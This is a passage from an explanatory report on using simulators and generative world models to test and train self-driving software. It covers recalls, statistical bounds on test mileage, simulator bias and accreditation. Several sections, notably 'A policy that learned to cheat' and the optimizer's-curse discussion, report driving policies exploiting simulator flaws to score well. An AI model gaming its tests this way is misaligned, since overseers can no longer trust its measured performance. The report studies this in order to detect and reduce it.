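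A similar problem arose with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations against Waymo from autumn 2025. The company updated all affected cars that November, partly to stop the software from giving too much priority to getting out of other vehicles' way. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had worked. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

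In the flood, the construction zones and the school-bus cases, the problem was at least partly how the software prioritized its goals. Better images alone wouldn't expose such faults. A test has to involve both goals at once, for example by combining a lane closure with another hazard that pushes the car towards the cones, because the software might drive well when it faces only one of them.

Another recall, in November 2026, shows how the order of events can matter. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. To reproduce this, a simulator has to keep the officer in the scene while the officer is hidden from the car, and the policy has to retain the last instruction. A generative simulator with a short memory could drop the officer from the scene unless a separate program tracked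 the officer's position.

### Was Waymo's world model at fault?

The recalls show that serious faults can remain after billions of miles of simulated driving, so total distance is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. Another million simulated miles in open lanes would not test how the software handles an unusual lane closure.

But a fault can reach the road for several reasons, most of them unrelated to the quality of the world model.

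| What may have happened before release | Would this be an error in the world model? |
|---|---|
| Nobody simulated that kind of situation | No |
| The generated scene was easier than the real one | Yes |
| The scene was right, but the scoring rules accepted the bad decision | No |
| The test revealed the fault, but the fix was incomplete | No |
| The fault depended on something outside the simulation, such as missing information about a planned closure | No |

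The recall files don't contain enough information to choose between these explanations. Waymo also hasn't said how much of its simulated driving uses the generative model, so it may not have tested freeway closures with that model.

The files can't show how often simulation misses faults, either, because they leave out the faults it caught before release. The public record might look the same whether simulation caught 999 faults out of 1,000 or 1 out of 2, since in both cases only one fault would remain that could lead to a recall.

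The recalls are also compatible with Waymo's overall safety figures. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The closed-lane incidents caused no crashes, so they wouldn't appear in that figure. A simulator could predict Waymo's crash rate correctly and still fail to predict any of these incidents.

Waymo could find out whether its world model was to blame by rebuilding the incidents in simulation and running the software that was in the cars at the time. If the simulated car also enters the closed lane, the simulator could reproduce the fault, and the problem lay in the choice of tests, the scoring or the response to the results. If the simulated car stays out, engineers could give the software the original sensor recordings up to the moment of the mistake. If the software then plans to enter the lane, something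 in the generated scene must have changed its decision.

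## How much can unlimited simulated miles add to a safety claim?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a developer can't drive each new version of its software far enough to learn how often it would cause one. Simulated driving is much cheaper, and the developer can produce as much of it as its computing power allows. The more closely the simulated result in each situation matches the real one, the more road driving simulation can replace.

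### The distance needed on the road

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report *Driving to Safety* calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. The report, written for RAND, a US research organisation, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in each mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. If that probability is only 5 per cent, a test of n miles without a death rules out a rate of F or higher with 95 per cent confidence:

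(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is very small. With the American traffic death rate as F, the result is 275 million miles, or about 443 million km. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer, because the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died.

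| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if none occurs | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The formula also assumes that F stays the same throughout the test, but a software update can change it. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles would fall short of 275 million even if one version had driven them all without a death. Baidu has driven more than 240 million fully driverless km, or about 150 million miles, according to Gasgoo.

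### What 700,000 km can show

Baidu's figure of more than 700,000 km (about 435,000 miles) of supervised driving per software version is roughly one six-hundredth of the distance in the RAND calculation. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk of deaths. A version 100 times as deadly as the average American driver would still have a 62 per cent chance of covering 700,000 km without killing anyone.

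The distance is also too short to compare crash rates with much confidence. A version that crashed twice as often as American drivers would have about a one in five chance of finishing it without a crash.

However, Baidu requires more than the absence of crashes. According to Gasgoo, Yang said a version must cover the distance without meeting any dangerous scenario. By the same formula, 700,000 km without one shows with 95 per cent confidence that such scenarios occur less than once every 233,000 km. The published accounts don't explain what Baidu counts as dangerous or how often such scenarios lead to a crash, so it's unclear how useful that figure is. The safety operator also complicates the count, because somebody has to judge what the car would have done if the operator hadn't taken over.

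The test is much better at catching common faults. A fault that appears about once every 100,000 km has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected over 700,000 km, if the test cars drive where the robotaxis will. Both Gasgoo and Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, describe 700,000 km as an average, so some versions may be driven less.

### Why simulated miles don't simply add up

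Baidu says its simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, about as much as one test car covers in three years (*Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). That matches the daily output of RAND's hypothetical fleet, so simulating 443 million km would also take about 12 years. With ten times the computers, it would take about 15 months.

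But completing that distance without a death would only show that deaths are rare in the simulator. If the simulator showed only one in ten of the fatal crashes that would really happen, the real death rate could still be ten times the benchmark. A simulator could miss that many crashes, since Vista showed only 9 of 100 real accidents half a second before impact.

A simulated estimate has two kinds of error. Random error comes from the luck of which situations and outcomes turn up, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. *Bias* is the difference between the average the simulator would give after endless runs and the correct value. More runs don't reduce it, because they all come from the same model and share its mistakes. The usual way to combine the two errors is:

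mean squared error = bias² + variance of one run / number of runs

Suppose a policy brakes too late in 2 per cent of real cut-ins and 3 per cent of simulated ones. The bias is 0.01, and the variance of one simulated run is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error. The last column assumes that the simulated average is exactly 3 per cent.

| Simulated cut-ins | Random error | Bias | Typical error | 95% interval from the simulation |
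|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 points | 1 point | 1.14 points | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 points | 1 point | 1.01 points | 2.7% to 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 1 point | 1.00 points | 2.97% to 3.03% |

With 1,000 runs, the interval still includes the correct value of 2 per cent, but a million runs narrow it so much that it excludes that value. A test of real cut-ins alone would reach a typical error of 1 point after 196 of them (0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²), so in this example even unlimited simulation is no more informative than 196 real cut-ins.

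The tester can't discover the simulator's bias by running more simulations. A second world model would help only if it made different mistakes, and models trained on similar driving logs probably make many of the same ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the program that evaluates the outcome also adds its own errors.

Robotics researchers have measured this kind of bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that world models predicted for robot policies with the correct rates, which came from a physics simulator. The baseline predictions roughly followed this line:

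predicted success = 0.919 × correct success + 0.087

A policy that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would therefore appear to succeed 18 per cent of the time, while one at 90 per cent would appear at 91. The bias was largest for bad policies because the models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. DreamTrue's own model cut the average bias to 0.42 percentage points, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its predictions for individual policies and tasks were still off by an average of 7 points. A developer testing one policy needs to know the bias for that policy, which an average over many policies does not show.

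*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared simulated results with trials on real robots and found that both world models it tested made the tasks look easier than they were. It ran only five real trials for each policy and task, so the size of the bias is uncertain, but its direction matches the survivorship bias of driving models. *From More to Better* (2026), on digital experiments, argues that the conditions that make simulation attractive can also make its bias harmful.

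### Using real runs to correct the simulator

A tester can measure the bias by running the same situations on the road and in simulation. Suppose the policy meets 1,000 cut-ins on the road and brakes late in 20 of them. In simulated versions of those cut-ins, it brakes late in 30, so the simulator's rate is one percentage point too high. If a million more simulated cut-ins give a rate of 2.9 per cent, the corrected estimate is 1.9 per cent.

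This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines a few real measurements with many predicted ones. The correction is called the *rectifier*. The bias cancels because it affects the million extra runs and the 1,000 paired ones equally.

*Control variates*, an older and closely related method, also adjusts how much weight the simulation gets. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied it to driving at NVIDIA:

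estimate = average of (real − β × simulated) over n pairs + β × average of k further simulated runs

The example above used β = 1. If the simulator is uninformative, the best β is near zero, and the estimate is close to the average of the real runs.

The formula also shows how much real testing the simulation can save. With unlimited simulated runs, the second average has no random error, and only the first contributes:

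variance = [Var(real) − 2β × Cov(real, simulated) + β² × Var(simulated)] / n

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the real and simulated results rise and fall together. The variance is lowest when β = Cov(real, simulated) / Var(simulated). Putting that value in gives:

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(real) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(real) / n, so simulation multiplies the number of real runs needed for the same precision by 1 − ρ². With only k extra simulated runs, this factor becomes 1 − ρ² × k / (k + n), which is a smaller reduction.

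| Correlation across situations | Real runs needed instead of 1,000 | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 510 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 190 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 98% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, which is very high for this purpose, about a fifth of the real driving would still be needed. Measuring the American death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 1.7 billion real miles instead of 8.8 billion, and about 18 people would die during the test.

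### Situations, not software versions

The correlation in this formula compares situations for a single version of the software, and is high if the same drives go badly on the road and in simulation. Xiaomi's correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 compare the overall results of six versions, so a developer can't use them in the formula to conclude that simulation would save about three quarters of the road tests.

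The totals can match even if the failures happen in different situations, as with OmniDreams and NuRec. If this happened for every version, the totals would correlate perfectly across versions, but the failures would have about zero correlation across situations, and pairing would save nothing.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) found a similar split in two standard control tasks, in which simulated figures learn to run or walk. When the learned world models ranked 45 policies for each task, they put about 98 per cent of pairs in the right order in one task and 90 per cent in the other.

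Ariq and Ahmad then started two policies from the same position and checked whether the world model made similar errors for both. If it did, the errors would largely cancel in a comparison, and choosing the better policy would take fewer real runs. The errors had correlations of only 0.007 and 0.090. These correlations compare the errors for two policies, unlike the one in the control-variate formula, but the lesson is similar, because good rankings didn't mean that matched runs were informative.

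The likely reason is that each run lasted 500 steps. Two policies that start in the same position soon move differently, and the world model then makes different errors for each. The same could happen when two versions of driving software enter a junction at slightly different speeds.

Ariq and Ahmad aimed to halve the number of real runs, but they saved none in one task and about a quarter in the other. With eight real comparisons, their method identified the best policy with confidence in only 13 per cent of the choices in the first task and none in the second.

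### How much pairing has saved in practice

Luo and colleagues tested control variates on real driving with an internal NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They had 138 real drives through intersections, each with a simulated counterpart, plus 781 drives that were only simulated. The closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 between the real and simulated drives. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 83 per cent, so the 138 real drives gave the same precision as 807 real drives would have given alone.

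This is strong evidence that the method works when the simulator closely follows the real drives. But the closest distance probably depends a lot on the recorded traffic, which would make a high correlation easy to achieve. A world model that generates new traffic might do much worse. All the real drives also came from one driving policy. A new version of that policy may have a different bias, so a tester would need at least some new real drives before trusting the correction.

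In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop simulations to predict the results of more resource-intensive closed-loop ones. The correlation was 0.79 for the average distance from the reference path in scenes near long vehicles. It was only about 0.43 for a measure closer to a crash, how often the ego vehicle came within one second of a collision at intersections. At that correlation, unlimited open-loop tests could reduce the number of closed-loop tests needed by at most 18 per cent.

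A four-legged robot gave the worst result. The correlation between its real and simulated errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs cut the variance by only 0.3 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. The network's prediction raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used up 50 of the 200 real runs.

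They write that matching the improved precision without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests. That figure leaves out the runs used for training. With those included, their own variances imply only about 6 per cent more. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) recommends including all real data used for tuning when counting how much data a method needs. That paper concerns simulated survey respondents, but the same accounting makes sense for driving tests.

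Crashes are harder still because each drive either has one or doesn't. Suppose one real situation in 1,000 ends in a crash, and the simulator reproduces 86 per cent of those crashes. If it never showed a false crash, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes would be 0.93. If it shows a false crash in 1 per cent of the safe situations, the correlation falls to 0.26, and pairing real runs with simulated ones reduces the number of real runs needed by only 7 per cent.

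The pairs also have to be representative. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes the usual procedure for robots, in which testers draw a large set of test situations and pick some at random for real trials. A driving company can't do that with situations too dangerous to stage. If it tests just the safe situations on the road, it learns the simulator's bias only in those situations.

The extra simulated runs must also come from the same mix of situations as the paired runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs real robot trials with simulated copies of the same scenes. A correction based on such pairs would not apply to scenes that a world model invented from a text prompt.

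Luo and colleagues add that their method estimates averages and may miss the worst cases. An update could leave the average distance to other cars unchanged while making a few drives much more dangerous.

### Simulating rare events more often

Random sampling wastes most of its runs on situations in which nothing happens. The number of runs needed to measure a small probability p with a relative error e is approximately:

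n ≈ 1 / (p × e²)

For a probability of 0.001 and a relative error of 1 per cent, that is 10 million runs, as *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) also calculates. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017) gives the formula, which in words is:

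crash rate = average of [crash (1 or 0) × real frequency / simulated frequency]

Suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins on the road is very tight. A tester simulates 5,000 tight cut-ins and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the policy crashes in 100 of the tight ones and none of the others. Tight cut-ins make up half of the simulation but only 0.01 per cent of real cut-ins, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two crashes per million cut-ins. If tight cut-ins were simulated only as often as they occur on the road, the tester would need about 50 million runs to produce 100 crashes.

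The method reduces the amount of simulation needed, but it doesn't remove the simulator's bias, and it can make false crashes distort the estimate more. Each ordinary cut-in has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a tight one. A single false crash among the ordinary cut-ins would raise the estimate from 2 per million to about 200 per million.

The simulation also has to include every kind of situation in which a crash could happen, a condition that *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states formally. If the policy also crashes when a cyclist falls from behind a parked van, and nobody simulates that, the estimate will omit those crashes however many cut-ins the tester runs. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) explains why it is difficult to choose which situations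 to simulate. The tester would ideally simulate only those that end in a crash, but finding that ideal selection requires knowing the crash rate that the tester is trying to measure.

The real frequency of tight cut-ins has to be measured on the road. If it is one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the policy's crash rate is ten times as high, even though nothing in the simulation has changed. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) treats reliable data on natural driving as a requirement for estimating risk.

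A world model can generate a flood with furniture floating in it or an elephant on the road, and the tester can count how often the driving policy fails there. But no one knows how often such invented scenes occur on real roads, and the tester can't infer it from how often the model generates them, because that depends on the prompt and training data.

Road data can at least set an upper limit on how often a rare event happens. If a fleet has driven 200 million miles without meeting a certain kind of event, the formula from the RAND calculation shows with 95 per cent confidence that it happens fewer than 1.5 times per 100 million miles. If the driving policy caused a death in half of these encounters, that event alone could add up to 0.75 deaths per 100 million miles, more than two thirds of the American rate for all causes. The true figure may be thousands of times lower, but simulating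 the event more often wouldn't show whether it is.

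## What goes wrong when the car is trained in the simulator that tests it?

Data from real drives can correct a simulator's bias only while the bias stays the same, and training the driving policy in that simulator can change the bias. Training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy tries actions, receives a score called the *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The policy therefore also learns behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

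### One round of training

Developers usually start with a policy that has learned to imitate human drivers. They freeze the world model's parameters and let the policy drive in the model. A program calculates a reward for each moment and adjusts the policy after each batch of drives.

*X-World 1.6* describes a published method of this kind, RoXDrive, which rewards safety, progress, comfort and staying near the centre of the lane. XPeng also trains policies in X-World but doesn't disclose its own settings.

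In Xiaomi's system, the policy plans a path. A conventional controller and a simple vehicle model then calculate where the car goes, and the world model generates the next frames. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Progress | Distance moved forward, scaled to at most 1 |
| Drivable area | Share of the car's four corners inside it |
| Leaving the road | −1 in severe cases, otherwise 0 |
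| Time to collision | 0 at 3 seconds or more, falling to −1 at 1.5 seconds |
| Collision | −1 if the car's outline overlaps another object |
| Comfort | Penalties for abrupt or excessive movement |

A second network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. If an action brings more than that, the difference, called the *advantage*, is positive, and the program makes the action more likely. The main part of the formula is:

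objective = average of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good action up to 20 per cent more likely raises the objective, but increasing its probability further doesn't, so one round can't change the policy much.

The policy can still change a lot over many rounds. Many methods therefore penalize the policy more the further it moves from the original one, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A large penalty keeps the policy close to human driving, where the world model has the most data, but also limits how much the policy can improve.

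Xiaomi tested the policy on 1,000 scenes it had not trained on, using the same simulator as in training. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports a collision rate of 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for the better of two policies without this training. That is a fall from 12 scenes to 4, which is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. The share of scenes completed rose from 95.2 to 96.3 per cent, and progress hardly changed.

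In one of Xiaomi's examples, a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. The policy without the extra training waits behind it and is hit from behind by a following car. The policy with the extra training avoids the collision by steering around the obstacle. Xiaomi doesn't say what controlled the following car, but if it was replaying a recording, the training may have taught the policy that waiting is dangerous, even though a driver behind it on a real street would normally stop too.

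Xiaomi calculates collisions from positions, so hitting a car that has vanished from the generated images still counts as a collision. If a simulator detected collisions from the images instead, survivorship bias would reward dangerous driving. A policy that drove at a van would still receive the reward for progress if the model removed the van before the collision.

### A policy that learned to cheat

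The company comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, has described a policy that exploited its simulator. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained policies in two simulators, a world model and a simpler program that redraws recorded frames from a slightly different position. The policy exploited the simpler one, whose redrawn images contain visible flaws that get worse the further the simulated car is from the recorded path.

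The policy was supposed to look at the road and steer back towards where a human would drive. But the flaws in the simulated images also showed how far the car had moved from the human's path, so the policy used them to predict the right action. Real camera images don't have these flaws, so a policy that relies on them would be missing that cue when driving on a real road.

The team's remedy was to restrict the network that processes the images to an output of about 700 bits, as much as 88 characters of plain text. During training, they added random noise to the network's outputs, which limits how much information each one can carry:

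bits per output = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, for example, each output carries one bit. The network then has little room for anything but the most useful information. It may still keep some of the simulator's flaws, since a flaw that predicts the right action well is useful information too. The published results don't include a policy trained without the limit, so they don't show how much the limit helped.

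The world model has errors of its own. When Goff and colleagues commanded a half-metre shift to one side, the generated video showed a smaller one. A policy trained on such video could learn to steer back too strongly for the offset it sees.

Xiaomi used a reward, but comma.ai trained its policies to copy a version of the world model that also receives frames from a few seconds later in the recording. This version uses those frames to compute how to get back to where the human driver ended up. The team then tested the policies in MetaDrive, a separate hand-built simulator, and on 1,500 recorded drives held out of training.

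| Training | Lane-keeping tests passed | Lane changes completed | Path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Simpler simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

MetaDrive doesn't use either simulator's images, so these results are good evidence that both policies had learned to steer and weren't just exploiting simulator flaws. The open-loop test on recordings ranked the three policies in nearly the opposite order, with the one that couldn't stay in its lane first.

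Both simulator-trained policies then steered real cars for 500 users over about two months, while a conventional program controlled the speed. Drivers had the system switched on for 52 per cent of the distance with the world-model policy and 48 per cent with the other. So a policy trained in a world model can be useful on real roads, but these figures don't measure how often drivers had to correct the system.

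### Why search finds errors

Some driving systems use a world model while they drive to predict the outcomes of many possible actions, then choose the action with the best predicted score. This goes wrong even if the model has no bias for any particular action.

Suppose ten actions are equally good, each with a true score of 50, and the model's predictions are off by these amounts:

−12, +3, +8, −5, +16, −1, +6, −9, +2, −8

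Although the errors average zero, the planner picks the fifth action, which is predicted to score 66 but actually scores 50. With other random errors, it would pick another action that also scores less than predicted. The more actions it compares, the larger this shortfall. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10.

| Equally good actions compared | Average predicted score of the chosen one | True score |
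|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 50 |

Here the planner loses nothing, because all the actions are equally good. It can lose a lot when the model predicts the scores of some actions less accurately than others. Suppose braking has a true score of 50, and the model predicts it exactly because human drivers often brake in that situation. Driving on has a true score of 30, but the recordings contain few examples of it, so the prediction has a standard deviation of 20. The planner will wrongly drive on about 16 per cent of the time. If it can choose among ten such poorly predicted manoeuvres with independent errors, it will pick one of them instead of braking 82 per cent of the time.

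Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, state the problem formally. Let J(a) be the predicted score of action a and J\*(a) its true score. The model's error is:

e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a)

Call the action with the highest predicted score â and the one with the highest true score a\*. The planner's *regret* is how much it loses by choosing â, or J\*(a\*) − J\*(â). Because the planner chose â, J(â) is at least as large as J(a\*). Writing each prediction as the true score plus the error and rearranging gives:

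0 ≤ regret ≤ e(â) − e(a\*)

If the error averages zero for every action in a fixed set, then e(a\*) averages zero, which leaves:

average of e(â) ≥ average regret ≥ 0

So the model overrates the chosen action on average, by at least as much as the planner loses. This result is called the *optimizer's curse*.

Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, but it does so over many drives. Random errors tend to average out over those drives, but the frozen world model repeats a systematic error every time, so the policy has thousands of chances to find it. The monsters' failure to fire in Ha and Schmidhuber's generated game was an error of this kind.

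### Learning from other drivers' failures

Qu and colleagues designed the SAFER planner to reduce these errors. Its world model takes an overhead drawing of the traffic and predicts the next 1.6 seconds in compressed form rather than as video. Ten times a second, the planner compares 135 possible manoeuvres in each of two rounds.

The first part of the remedy is training data with many failures. In CARLA, the team let 13 half-trained policies drive until something went wrong. They also made a competent policy brake when it should go, or keep accelerating when it should brake. At every step, a program recorded what the competent policy would have done. This produced about 610 hours of driving with more than 30,000 collisions.

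The second part is a network that estimates the probability of a collision within the 1.6 seconds. Hard braking and danger often occur together in driving data, so such a network can wrongly learn that braking causes collisions. To prevent this, the training program makes a copy of each recorded manoeuvre with more braking and applies a penalty if the estimated risk goes up:

penalty = average of max(0, risk with more braking − risk as driven)

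Finally, the planner drives in CARLA for about 28 hours, and the program uses the results to update the world model, the predicted rewards and the risk estimate. This corrects errors in the situations that the planner's own choices lead to.

The team tested each step on 76 routes, driving each route three times. The driving score again combines route completion and violations.

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
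|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no planning | 0.647 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Planning with the world model | 0.620 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| With the risk estimate | 0.702 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| With updates from its own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| With more pedestrian failures in the data | 0.801 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Planning with the world model alone didn't improve the score, and the car ran four times as many red lights. The optimizer's curse would lead us to expect this, although the experiment can't show that it was the cause. The risk estimate and the updates each brought a gain too large to be explained by chance. Updating only the predicted movements, not the rewards or the risk, brought no clear gain.

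The data may matter more than the planner. DreamerV3, an existing method that trains a policy inside its own world model, scored 0.82 after learning from the same failures and hit only 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km. The updates didn't help in the two towns with no training data. SAFER trained and drove only in simulators, so the CARLA results show that it can correct a world model's errors about CARLA, but they don't show that it can correct for differences between CARLA and real roads.

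The team's second simulator was MetaDrive, with traffic that replayed recordings and so could not react to the car. The braking rule is sensible on a real road but was partly wrong in this simulator, where slowing down can get the car hit from behind, so the team had to switch it off during the updates.

### What a good score in the training simulator means

SAFER's own collisions show most clearly how a risk estimate becomes less reliable as a test once the planner uses it to choose plans. On recorded collisions, the estimate was above 50 per cent from one second before impact in at least 95 per cent of cases, and it never got that high in 150 safe stretches of driving. But the finished planner still had 68 collisions while moving, and the estimate for its chosen plan rose above 50 per cent before only about three of them.

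Part of the difference may be that the recorded collisions came from the training data. But selection would produce the same pattern, because the planner rejects manoeuvres with a high estimated risk, so most of the remaining collisions are those the estimate misses. A tester who relied on the planner's own risk estimate would have concluded that the planner almost never crashes. The estimate was still useful, because it was usually higher before a collision than in safe driving, but a tester would need a far lower alarm threshold.

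The same applies to a policy's score in the simulator where it trained:

gain in simulation = real gain + change in the simulator's error

Training raises the left side, but the simulator alone can't show which term on the right has increased. Xiaomi's eight avoided collisions could all be real improvements, or several could be like the one in which a following car failed to stop.

Training the car in the simulator can also make earlier checks of that simulator invalid. Xiaomi found that its simulator and the road ranked six software versions in the same order, but it doesn't say whether any of them had trained in that simulator. If none had, the agreement is weak evidence that the simulator can judge a version that has. Similarly, a correction based on matched real and simulated drives may not apply to a version trained in the simulator if the drives used only versions that weren't.

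### How independent is a second simulator?

The obvious safeguard is to test in a different simulator, as comma.ai did with MetaDrive. How much this helps depends on whether the two simulators make the same mistakes. In the example with ten equally good actions, the chosen one looked about 15 points too good. If a second simulator has errors of the same size, their correlation with the first one's errors determines how much of that remains:

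average error in the second simulator = correlation × 15

With a correlation of zero, the second simulator gives the true score of 50 on average. At 0.5 it gives about 58, and at 1 it gives 65, the same as the first simulator.

Two world models trained on the same fleet's recordings probably have strongly correlated errors, because both lack examples of the same crashes and unusual manoeuvres. Training a second copy from a different random start wouldn't add those examples. Models from different companies can also share parts. X-World started from Wan2.2, a public video generator, and uses its autoencoder unchanged, so another simulator with that autoencoder would lose the same fine detail.

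Two models with the same starting point can still behave differently. Vista and the neutral world model both started from Stable Video Diffusion, but only the neutral model showed most of the real crashes, probably because it had trained on accident videos. A developer can measure how much two simulators' errors overlap by running the same real events in both and checking whether they go wrong in the same cases.

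Simulators of different kinds are more likely to have different errors. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a driving policy in 3D reconstructions of real streets, and such a policy could then be tested in a generative simulator. *DriveZero* (2026) first trains a policy without camera images, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, and then transfers what it has learned to a policy that uses only cameras. In those worlds, some of the other road users replay recordings, some follow fixed rules and some follow a learned policy, which makes it harder for the policy in training to exploit the flaws of any one kind. But if the training and test simulators replay the same recorded traffic, a policy that has learned never to wait will pass in both.

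A separate test simulator also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team compares a hundred versions of the planner in it and keeps the best, the team is selecting for high scores in that simulator, much as training in it would, so the winner's score will be too high. A developer can slow this down by setting aside a set of real incidents, testing on them rarely, and never using them to train the planner or choose between versions.

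Only tests on real roads give results free of the errors the simulators share, and little road evidence has been published for policies trained this way. Yang, Wang and colleagues list limited testing in real vehicles among the main difficulties in evaluating them. Comma.ai has published how much drivers used its system, XPeng has published only its testers' impressions, and Xiaomi's collision figures come entirely from simulation. A direct check would be to drive the policy on real roads before and after simulator training, and compare the change in late braking or hazardous lane changes with the simulator's prediction.

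## What would make a simulated result count as safety evidence?

A developer who uses a simulator to look for faults can check each fault it shows and discard the false alarms. A thousand simulated drives in which nothing went wrong can't be checked this way. To use them as evidence that a car is safe, the developer needs a reason to believe that the simulator would have shown a failure if there had been one.

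Engineers assess simulators through a procedure called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a simulator works as its designers intended, and validation compares its results with reality. Accreditation is the decision to accept the simulator for a stated purpose.

### How engineers accredit a conventional simulator

Suppose a carmaker wants to simulate whether a car stops for a pedestrian. The engineers first state the intended use, for example automatic braking on dry roads at up to 50 kilometres per hour. They then brake a real car 40 times on a test track, simulate the same runs and compare the stopping distances.

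If the simulated car stops up to 0.6 metres shorter than the real one, the engineers can allow for the error by counting a simulated run as a pass only if the car stops with, say, a metre to spare. They also state which conditions the results cover. A pass on a wet road or at 80 kilometres per hour doesn't count, because nobody has compared the simulator with a real car in those conditions.

Oefinger and colleagues explain that accreditation aims for a simulator that is accurate enough for its declared use, not as realistic as possible. For example, a simulator can have crude graphics if the test concerns only the brakes.

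Two international standards for automated driving follow similar principles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety with test scenarios.

ISO also has guidelines for qualifying a complete virtual test environment, but they don't cover validating the individual models inside it, such as a simulated camera. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describes a handbook that shows whether a sensor model is credible in the particular simulator that uses it, and calls for developers to write similar documents for every other part of the environment.

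### Why a learned simulator is harder to accredit

A conventional simulator calculates braking distance with an equation that includes road friction. An engineer can read the equation and predict what should happen if the friction changes. If the simulator matches the test track at 40 and 50 kilometres per hour, the engineer has good reason to trust it at 45.

A generative model contains no explicit equation for braking distance. The braking distance in its video depends on millions or billions of learned parameters. If that distance matches real braking at two speeds, the match is therefore weaker evidence about a third speed than it would be for a simulator that uses an equation, and much weaker evidence about a different street.

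Conventional testing uses a trusted simulator to evaluate untrusted driving software. When the simulator is a world model, it is itself an untested product of machine learning, which Oefinger and colleagues call a trust inversion. A world model's limits are also harder to state, because they depend on its training data rather than on an engineer's specification.

Some of a generative simulator's error can be measured, although they argue that none can, because the simulator produces futures for which no recording exists. Their argument holds for a single invented scene, but the Wisconsin team measured how often world models missed real crashes, and Zhu and colleagues measured how much a policy's plans changed between real and generated frames. However, a developer can't directly check whether those errors stay the same in scenes that no camera recorded.

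How much new evidence a simulator needs also depends on what its world model does. OmniDreams replaces only the cameras, so engineers could assess NVIDIA's vehicle model in the usual way and treat OmniDreams as a sensor model. BirdDreams also generates the movements of surrounding traffic, so its developers would have to show that the simulated drivers react realistically.

### Five levels of evidence

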